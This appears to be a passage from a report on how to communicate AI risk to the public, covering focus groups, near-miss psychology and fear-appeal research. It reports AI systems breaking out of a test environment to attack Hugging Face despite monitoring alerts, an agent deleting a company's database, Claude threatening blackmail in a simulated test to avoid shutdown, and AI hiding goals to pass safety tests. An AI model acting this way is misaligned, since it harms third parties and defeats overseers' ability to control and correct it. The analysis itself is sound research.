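Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, held focus groups about AI risk on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They took "dial tests", turning a dial up or down as they listened to a script.

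The first script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models it was testing for hacking skills had broken out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

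Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people no longer dismissed the catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering. The firm now recommends this order:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, with Hugging Face as the example.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens humans by itself.
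4. Remedies, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

Starting with jobs and children fits the MaxDiff ranking, where those themes did best. But Engagious had settled on most of this order before the research began, and it doesn't report trying any other.

It is also hard to know how much of the change was due to Hugging Face. Focus groups are small, and Engagious published no head count, dial scores or percentages. The second script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which might have made listeners less suspicious. It also called AI dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people dumber, a claim that had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them. Two or three weeks of AI news, including the gym story, had also passed.

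It is also unclear which catastrophe people came to believe in. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, used the title's words to describe what the same systems could do for a "malicious actor". He didn't think the AI had gone rogue. "It was told to do it, and it did it," he said. He was only half right, because OpenAI had asked for hacking but not for an attack on another company. Still, a participant who understood the story as Webb did would have become more worried about criminals using AI and learned little about misalignment.

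The incident was also far more serious than any errand. If that story persuades people, a story about a gym waitlist might not.

### When a small accident alarms people

The psychologist Paul Slovic's idea of "signal value" may explain why one incident might succeed where three famous executives failed. According to slides from Decision Research, where he worked, an accident's signal value is how much new information people think it gives about the chance of similar or worse accidents. The slides' examples are the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. All three killed people, so they don't show that a small accident can have the same effect.

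The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a better example. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone (*The Social Amplification of Risk*, 1988). The accident still devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more nervous about chemical factories and genetic engineering. A train crash that kills many people can cause much less public alarm, because people feel they understand trains. When something goes slightly wrong in a reactor, they may conclude that the people in charge don't understand it or can't control it, and expect worse.

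The Hugging Face breach fits this description well. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI had also missed a chance to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

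Executives who warn about AI are not reporting a new event. Kasperson and colleagues also point out that listeners judge a message partly by its source, and may believe a nuclear company's press release less than an independent scientist. This might explain the conservatives' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei, although people usually distrust companies for playing down a danger, and these executives were warning of one. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the company responsible both confirmed what had happened.

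#### What retelling does to a risk

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why some minor events cause an outcry while some serious hazards hardly bother anyone. They argued that everyone who passes on news of a risk, from scientists and reporters to friends, strengthens some parts of it and weakens others. They called both effects social amplification. Four features of the information matter most: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images bring to mind.

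Repetition makes a claim more believable, especially when it seems to come from several sources. Reports of the gym incident mostly repeated one man's account, so reading four of them gave little more evidence than reading one. Disputes between experts can make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message. For example, comparing an email program to HAL 9000 associates lost messages with a murderous computer.

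The effects can also spread to harmless products. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A frightening story about one company's agent could similarly put people off safe assistants from other companies.

People can also worry too little. The paper's examples of dampened risks include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in houses, which are all serious but don't feel new. Errand examples may also come to worry people too little, since assistants that do chores are becoming ordinary products. A cancelled booking was news in August 2026, but the hundredth may seem more like a train crash than a reactor accident. Raghavan and Schneier raise a similar concern, writing that modern economies absorb enormous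 changes before anyone has time to decide whether they wanted them.

These ideas are more useful for explaining a reaction than for predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether a theory built on it could predict the public's response to a new risk. They could have used it to explain a panic over the gym story by citing the unfamiliar technology, or to explain public indifference by citing the familiar setting.

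### When a lucky escape reassures people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied near misses, which are events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance didn't. For one experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and rated the manager differently only after a failure.

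Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure, but the danger felt smaller to them.

Later experiments, with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University, dealt with floods and hurricanes. According to a summary on Newswise, people who had escaped flood damage by luck chose less insurance than people without that experience, and sometimes none. Those who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. Risk professionals made the same choices as the general public.

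A study cited in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon's *Close encounters* explains the alternative, which is to see it as a disaster that almost happened. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city copes well with hurricanes or that it was nearly destroyed. Those who think the city copes well are less likely to prepare for the next storm.

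Storytellers can avoid giving false comfort by stressing how close things came to disaster, but this doesn't seem to make people more cautious. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that research shows people who hear that luck alone prevented a disaster take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found much the same in a hurricane experiment. People who read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general, but no keener on taking risks.

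#### Does this happen outside experiments?

The evidence from real storms is weaker. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida by phone over five days in 2019, as Dorian approached. The hurricane never made landfall there. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered again and reported less worry about flooding than during the threat. Worry would probably fall after any storm, and the study doesn't show that it fell below its level before Dorian appeared.

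An older study found little sign of complacency. As Dillon describes it, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. That unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year.

People also differ in how they read the same event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as alarming or reassuring. Scores on the scale helped to predict how people responded to an imagined disaster that didn't quite happen. The same errand example could therefore worry one listener and comfort another.

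#### Comfort can be reasonable

Sandman suspects that safety professionals find near misses alarming because they know roughly how often such events end in an accident. To them, more near misses mean more accidents soon. Most other people don't know how often that happens, so to them each harmless near miss is evidence that accidents are rare.

Suppose Ruth wonders how often an AI mishap turns into a disaster. She thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. She then hears about 20 mishaps, none of which became a disaster.

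- If the rate is 1 in 10, the chance of 20 harmless mishaps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.
- If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.
- The probability she should now give to the higher rate is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.98), or about 11%, down from 50%.

Ruth reasoned correctly from 20 errand examples and became much less worried, but she may be wrong to assume that future mishaps will be like the first 20. She can learn little from an assistant that can only cancel bookings about how a far more capable system would fail. Anyone who uses the examples as a warning has to explain why the odds might change. Adding more examples without that explanation could make people even less worried.

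### The inbox and the gym, told both ways

The research on near misses is only a rough guide here, because neither incident was a near miss for humanity. Andrew's agent was never close to doing anything worse than upsetting a gym's customers, so it would be false to present that story as a catastrophe narrowly avoided. People in the hurricane experiments also answered questions about the same hazard they had just escaped, whereas listeners to an errand example have to think about a different and much larger one.

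The most worrying details of the gym incident are that the agent used a flaw it had found against a stranger and couldn't undo the result. They suggest that an agent with better skills and more access might do more harm. The missing check on the gym's website makes the problem look like one a programmer could fix in an afternoon, but a storyteller should still mention that the check was missing, because it is part of what happened.

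Yue's job can make her story either alarming or funny. If a director of alignment can't control her own assistant, listeners may wonder who can, and that kind of doubt about experts gives an accident high signal value. But the press mostly treated the story as comedy, and her run to the Mac mini, though it could be frightening, is also quite funny.

The weeks of success on a small test inbox are less amusing than the rest of the story but probably matter more, because a much more powerful AI could also pass its tests and then fail at a bigger job. Still, people who hear the story and expect a software fix are largely right. Telling it more ominously would increase its signal value, but only because the story would be less accurate.

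### The leap that looks like a trick

A listener might follow the gym story and then feel cheated when it turns out to be about extinction, as though the speaker had chosen an ordinary setting to lure them in. They agreed only that an assistant had behaved badly, but the speaker now acts as though they had agreed to much more.

The objection is partly fair. Andrew's agent didn't resist being switched off, and its behaviour doesn't show that people couldn't stop a stronger one. Axios moved from a small incident to a large risk in one short article, and a reader who thought the first example was overblown would have little reason to trust the last.

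Raghavan and Schneier avoid the problem by not mentioning extinction. Their examples include one between the gym and Hugging Face in size, in which an agent ran into trouble during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all the backups. They conclude only that the public should have a say. This gives sceptical readers less to object to, but it doesn't explain why some researchers fear extinction.

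Another way is to be open about the limits of the evidence. A speaker could say that one agent has harmed a stranger to complete a chore and that others have broken out of a test and attacked a company, but that no AI has permanently escaped human control. The audience can then judge the argument about extinction as a prediction. Engagious did something a little like this when it admitted in its second script that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants responded by naming films, including *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks start killing people. The admission may have made the script seem more honest, but it also reminded participants of the malicious machines that errand examples are supposed to avoid.

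Some speakers may not need to convince people that small incidents point to large risks. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they were worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation".

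## Do apocalyptic warnings make people fatalistic?

The script that Engagious recommends ends with remedies. Research on fear appeals (messages that try to change people's minds or behaviour by frightening them) suggests that the remedies matter, because people who hear about a terrible danger but not how to prevent it may try to reduce their fear rather than the danger.

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed this idea into the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. The theory was meant to explain why frightening messages work in some studies and fail in others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make when they hear a warning. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the remedy works and whether they can carry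 it out.

| | The remedy seems to work and to be within reach | The remedy seems useless or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat seems serious** | People try to reduce the danger | People try to reduce their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation |
| **The threat seems minor** | People do nothing | People do nothing |

Witte's example is skin cancer. Someone who believes that sunscreen works will wear it at the beach, while someone who believes it is too late for them will try not to think about cancer. A scarier message makes both reactions stronger, so it makes the second person avoid the subject even more.

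Many people fall between these two because they have limited faith in the remedy. They respond well as the threat grows, until it seems too big for the remedy, which Witte calls the critical point. They then stop trying to reduce the danger and try to manage their fear instead. A campaigner who has persuaded such people with an alarming story about AI could therefore lose them by making the story more alarming.

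According to the model, both restaurant stories should run into trouble. The story about the full booking sheet describes an enormous threat and gives the listener almost nothing to do about it. The one about Ruth's table describes a minor threat with easy remedies, and Witte uses radon gas to illustrate how people respond in such cases. Testing a house for radon was simple and cheap, but many people assumed that their own levels were below average and didn't test.

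Avoidance differs slightly from fatalism. A person who denies the danger expects nothing to happen, while a fatalist expects the worst, but neither will write to a politician. Witte also counts angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. That classification makes some sense for a health campaign meant to get people to wear sunscreen, but campaigners for AI regulation might welcome an angry protest.

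### Does fear backfire?

Organisations that run health campaigns disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 248 samples, with 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who saw a milder message or none.

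Some of the messages included an efficacy statement, which told people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out. Messages with one had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Efficacy statements therefore help, as Witte's model predicts, but frightening messages still seem to persuade people a little without them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

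Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, but it was based on only 21 samples, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. These results show no sign of a point beyond which more fear makes a message less effective, but they don't rule one out.

An average can also hide bad reactions, because it still rises if a warning persuades most of its audience but makes a few people give up. These studies measured whether people moved towards the recommendation, not whether they felt hopeless.

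*Threatening communication* reaches a less optimistic conclusion from a much stricter selection of studies. It covers only the six experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the remedy and measured what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six experiments is a small sample, but they are the closest test of the model.

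Evidence about behaviour is generally weak in this research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear appeals mostly improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without frightening material and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

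#### "It works" or "you can do it"?

An efficacy statement can claim that people are able to take an action or that the action works. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) tried to separate the effects of these two claims. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behaviour.

| What the frightening message told people | Average effect, in standard deviations |
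|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 |
| The remedy doesn't work well | 0.23 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| You can do it | 0.29 |
| It is difficult to do | 0.09 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 |

Telling people that the remedy worked made a clear difference, but telling them that they could carry it out didn't. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive effect, which doesn't fit the idea that hopeless warnings drive people away. Messages that called the remedy difficult had no detectable effect.

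Most of these comparisons are between different studies, whose messages also differed in other ways. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. Bigsby and Albarracín reused about half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, and Albarracín worked on both papers, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

About 80% of the messages concerned health. For warnings about the environment or society, the average effect was only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Warnings about AI catastrophe are probably more like the environmental ones, because readers can protect themselves from tetanus with an injection but can do little to affect whether a company loses control of its AI.

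### What happened with climate change?

Climate campaigners have debated apocalyptic warnings for longer than AI campaigners have. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally did little to get people personally involved. Less threatening images that connected the problem with everyday concerns tended to do better.

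This is encouraging for people who use errand examples. But everyday images of climate change still show climate change itself, whereas Ruth's table shows a much smaller problem than the one that worries researchers.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the best-known experiments on dire climate warnings. Their paper *Apocalypse Soon?* proposes that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting the science. The first experiment had 97 undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The second had 45 people online, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

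Among people who strongly believed in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern. The pattern among strong believers fits Witte's model, because the effect of the same frightening facts depended on whether a remedy came with them.

But the samples were small for such a specific result. Dividing 97 students by which of two messages they read, and then by whether their belief in a just world is strong or weak, leaves about 24 in each group. A decade later, Willer and Feinberg, with Abeles and another colleague, wrote in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021) that psychologists still disagreed about whether dire messages and solutions interact at all. The original experiments are too weak to show that dire warnings generally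 lead to denial.

A much larger study suggests that the answer depends on what you want people to do. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested several climate messages in 63 countries. The gloomy message did well at getting people to share information about climate change, but badly at getting them to do a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

Sharing a post takes a few seconds, and passing on a warning may relieve some of the fear. The people who skipped the task may have felt that trees wouldn't help, or they may have found it boring, so this isn't clear evidence of fatalism. It does mean that a campaign about AI extinction could spread widely online and still motivate few people to make an effort.

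### Do reminders of death make people shut the message out?

Some critics have a more basic objection to extinction as a subject, which is that it reminds people of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause so much anxiety that people defend themselves by pushing the thought away or clinging to their existing view of the world. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which reports the MaxDiff study, argues that a message like the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then triggers these defences, which make people dismiss it.

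The theory has had trouble with replication. In one of its classic experiments, people who had just thought about their own death more strongly preferred someone who praised their country to someone who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment in a group of laboratories, some of them advised by the original researchers, and couldn't reproduce the effect with or without that advice.

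That failure weakens the theory, but the experiment didn't test whether people shut out warnings. Tannenbaum and colleagues came closer to testing this, because 89 of their 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should work better or worse, and the data supported none of them.

There is one hint in the critics' favour. When researchers measured people's reactions on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. People may have pushed the thought of death away, or the studies may have differed in other ways. The messages about death still persuaded people on average, and when researchers waited more than two weeks to measure reactions, their effect was 0.35.

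*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that succeeded in mobilising the public. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that nuclear war felt real to people who remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This may be right, but it concerns how real the danger seemed, not how people react to reminders of death. If such reminders made people disengage, those memories should have made the film less effective.

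People also don't seem to shut out warnings about AI, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's frightening article both shifted readers' views. Extinction still came last in the MaxDiff ranking, but fear of death probably isn't the main reason.

### What 97 readers of doomsday articles thought afterwards

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* contains some of the most direct evidence on AI, although its main subject is whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. Betty Li Hou and three colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science between January and May 2026. They kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer wording. The other 97 read three alarming articles:

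- An overview of catastrophic risks compared AI with nuclear weapons and described how an AI might seek power.
- A *New York Times* article covered Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, leaving Google to warn about it.
- A report by Anthropic described a simulated test in which its Claude model had control of a company's email account. Claude discovered that an executive planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal his affair.

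Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table shows average answers on scales with five points.

| | Doomsday readers, before | Doomsday readers, after | Change | Change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

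Hou and colleagues judged these changes using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. They treated anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society. For loss of control it was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

People reported slightly less worry about losing control of AI after reading about blackmail and nuclear weapons, probably because the questions changed. Beforehand, they rated fairly mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who read the doomsday articles. Those articles may therefore have made people more worried about control than they would otherwise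 have been, though Hou and colleagues didn't test this comparison.

The questions about safety testing changed too, but this can't easily explain the drop, because confidence rose in all four of the other groups.

Human-like wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. People who read the doomsday story, however, used more human-like language themselves when they described a conversation with a chatbot. The choice of story may therefore matter more than the wording for someone trying to explain misalignment without suggesting that the machine is spiteful.

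#### Had they given up, or had they learned something?

The first article warns that an AI might hide its goals to pass a safety test, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Someone who reads this and then has less confidence in safety testing has understood the article, even though that loss of confidence can look like the start of fatalism. The survey can't show whether readers lowered their confidence by the right amount.

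Hou and colleagues asked about only one remedy, testing, while a fatalist would lose faith in every remedy. Readers who trust tests less may want better tests, outside inspectors or a pause in development. They also ranked developers about as responsible for harm as they had before, which you would not expect from people who thought nobody could do anything.

The articles do encourage some fatalism, though. The *New York Times* reported Hinton's view that competition between technology companies might be impossible to stop. The overview of catastrophic risks called for "immediate, proactive measures", but readers didn't learn what those measures were.

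Even a reasonable loss of confidence could cause the problem Witte describes. The articles made the threat seem bigger and a well-known remedy seem weaker, and that combination brings people to the critical point. Campaigners often ask for safety testing, so a speaker who says AI may cheat on tests and then asks the audience to support testing needs to explain why testing is still worthwhile. It would help to describe a test that is harder to cheat on, or a second remedy that doesn't depend on tests.

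The experiment also can't separate the effects of apocalyptic framing from those of examples of assistants misbehaving. The Claude story is about an assistant that handles a company's email, which is much closer to an everyday errand than to an apocalyptic scenario. People read all three articles before answering, so any of them could have caused the change.

### How would a survey detect fatalism?

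Most polls measure how worried people are. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and their own 2025 survey of five countries, in which 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. These figures don't measure whether people think AI's course can be changed. Raghavan and Schneier's remark that people experience AI as something like the weather is a plausible impression, not a measurement.

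A survey could detect fatalism by asking people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe twice, first if AI companies carry on as they are and then if governments introduce a particular rule. If Ruth answers 30% and 10%, she believes the rule would remove two thirds of the risk. If she answers 30% and 29%, she is close to fatalistic about that rule, although she might have more faith in another.

Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience only for the first estimate, and someone who gives a high number may still be certain that regulation would prevent the disaster. A survey of fatalism would also need a question about whether people like Ruth could help get the regulation passed, because she might think it would work perfectly but that politicians will never listen to her.

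### Remedies that work for Ruth

Errand examples have an advantage here because their remedies are easy to picture. Ruth can limit what her assistant can do with her email, choose services that let her undo a mistake, and tell the assistant to ask before it cancels anything.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals benefit from saying that a remedy works, but not from saying that it is easy. A storyteller should therefore probably explain why limiting an assistant's access helps ("An assistant that can't delete emails can't empty your inbox") rather than stress how easy it is ("It only takes two minutes").

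Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) than a repeated one (0.21). Ruth can change a permission setting once, but she would have to approve bookings for as long as she uses the assistant, and she may start pressing "yes" without reading.

The trouble is that these remedies may not scale to the larger risk:

- **Asking first** relies on the system to describe honestly what it is about to do. A system that could hide its goals during a test could also hide them in a request for approval.
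- **Limiting access** relies on the limits holding, and OpenAI's didn't hold in the Hugging Face case.
- **Undoing the action** works for a restaurant booking, if the table is still free. A permanent loss of human control is, by definition, something that people can't undo.

A listener could adjust a few settings, feel that the problem is under control and lose interest. The fear research doesn't help prevent this, because it measures whether a message persuades people, and false reassurance may be as persuasive as true reassurance.

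The household remedies do have larger counterparts. Regulators could require approval before a company releases a powerful model, and companies could restrict what an unreleased model can access. A speaker could use Ruth's permissions screen to explain why such limits matter, then admit that she can't set them for OpenAI and that they have already failed at least once. That gives the audience something to ask for without promising that it will work. These admissions may also weaken the audience's belief in the remedy, and researchers would need an experiment to find out whether people who hear them still think it is worth asking for.
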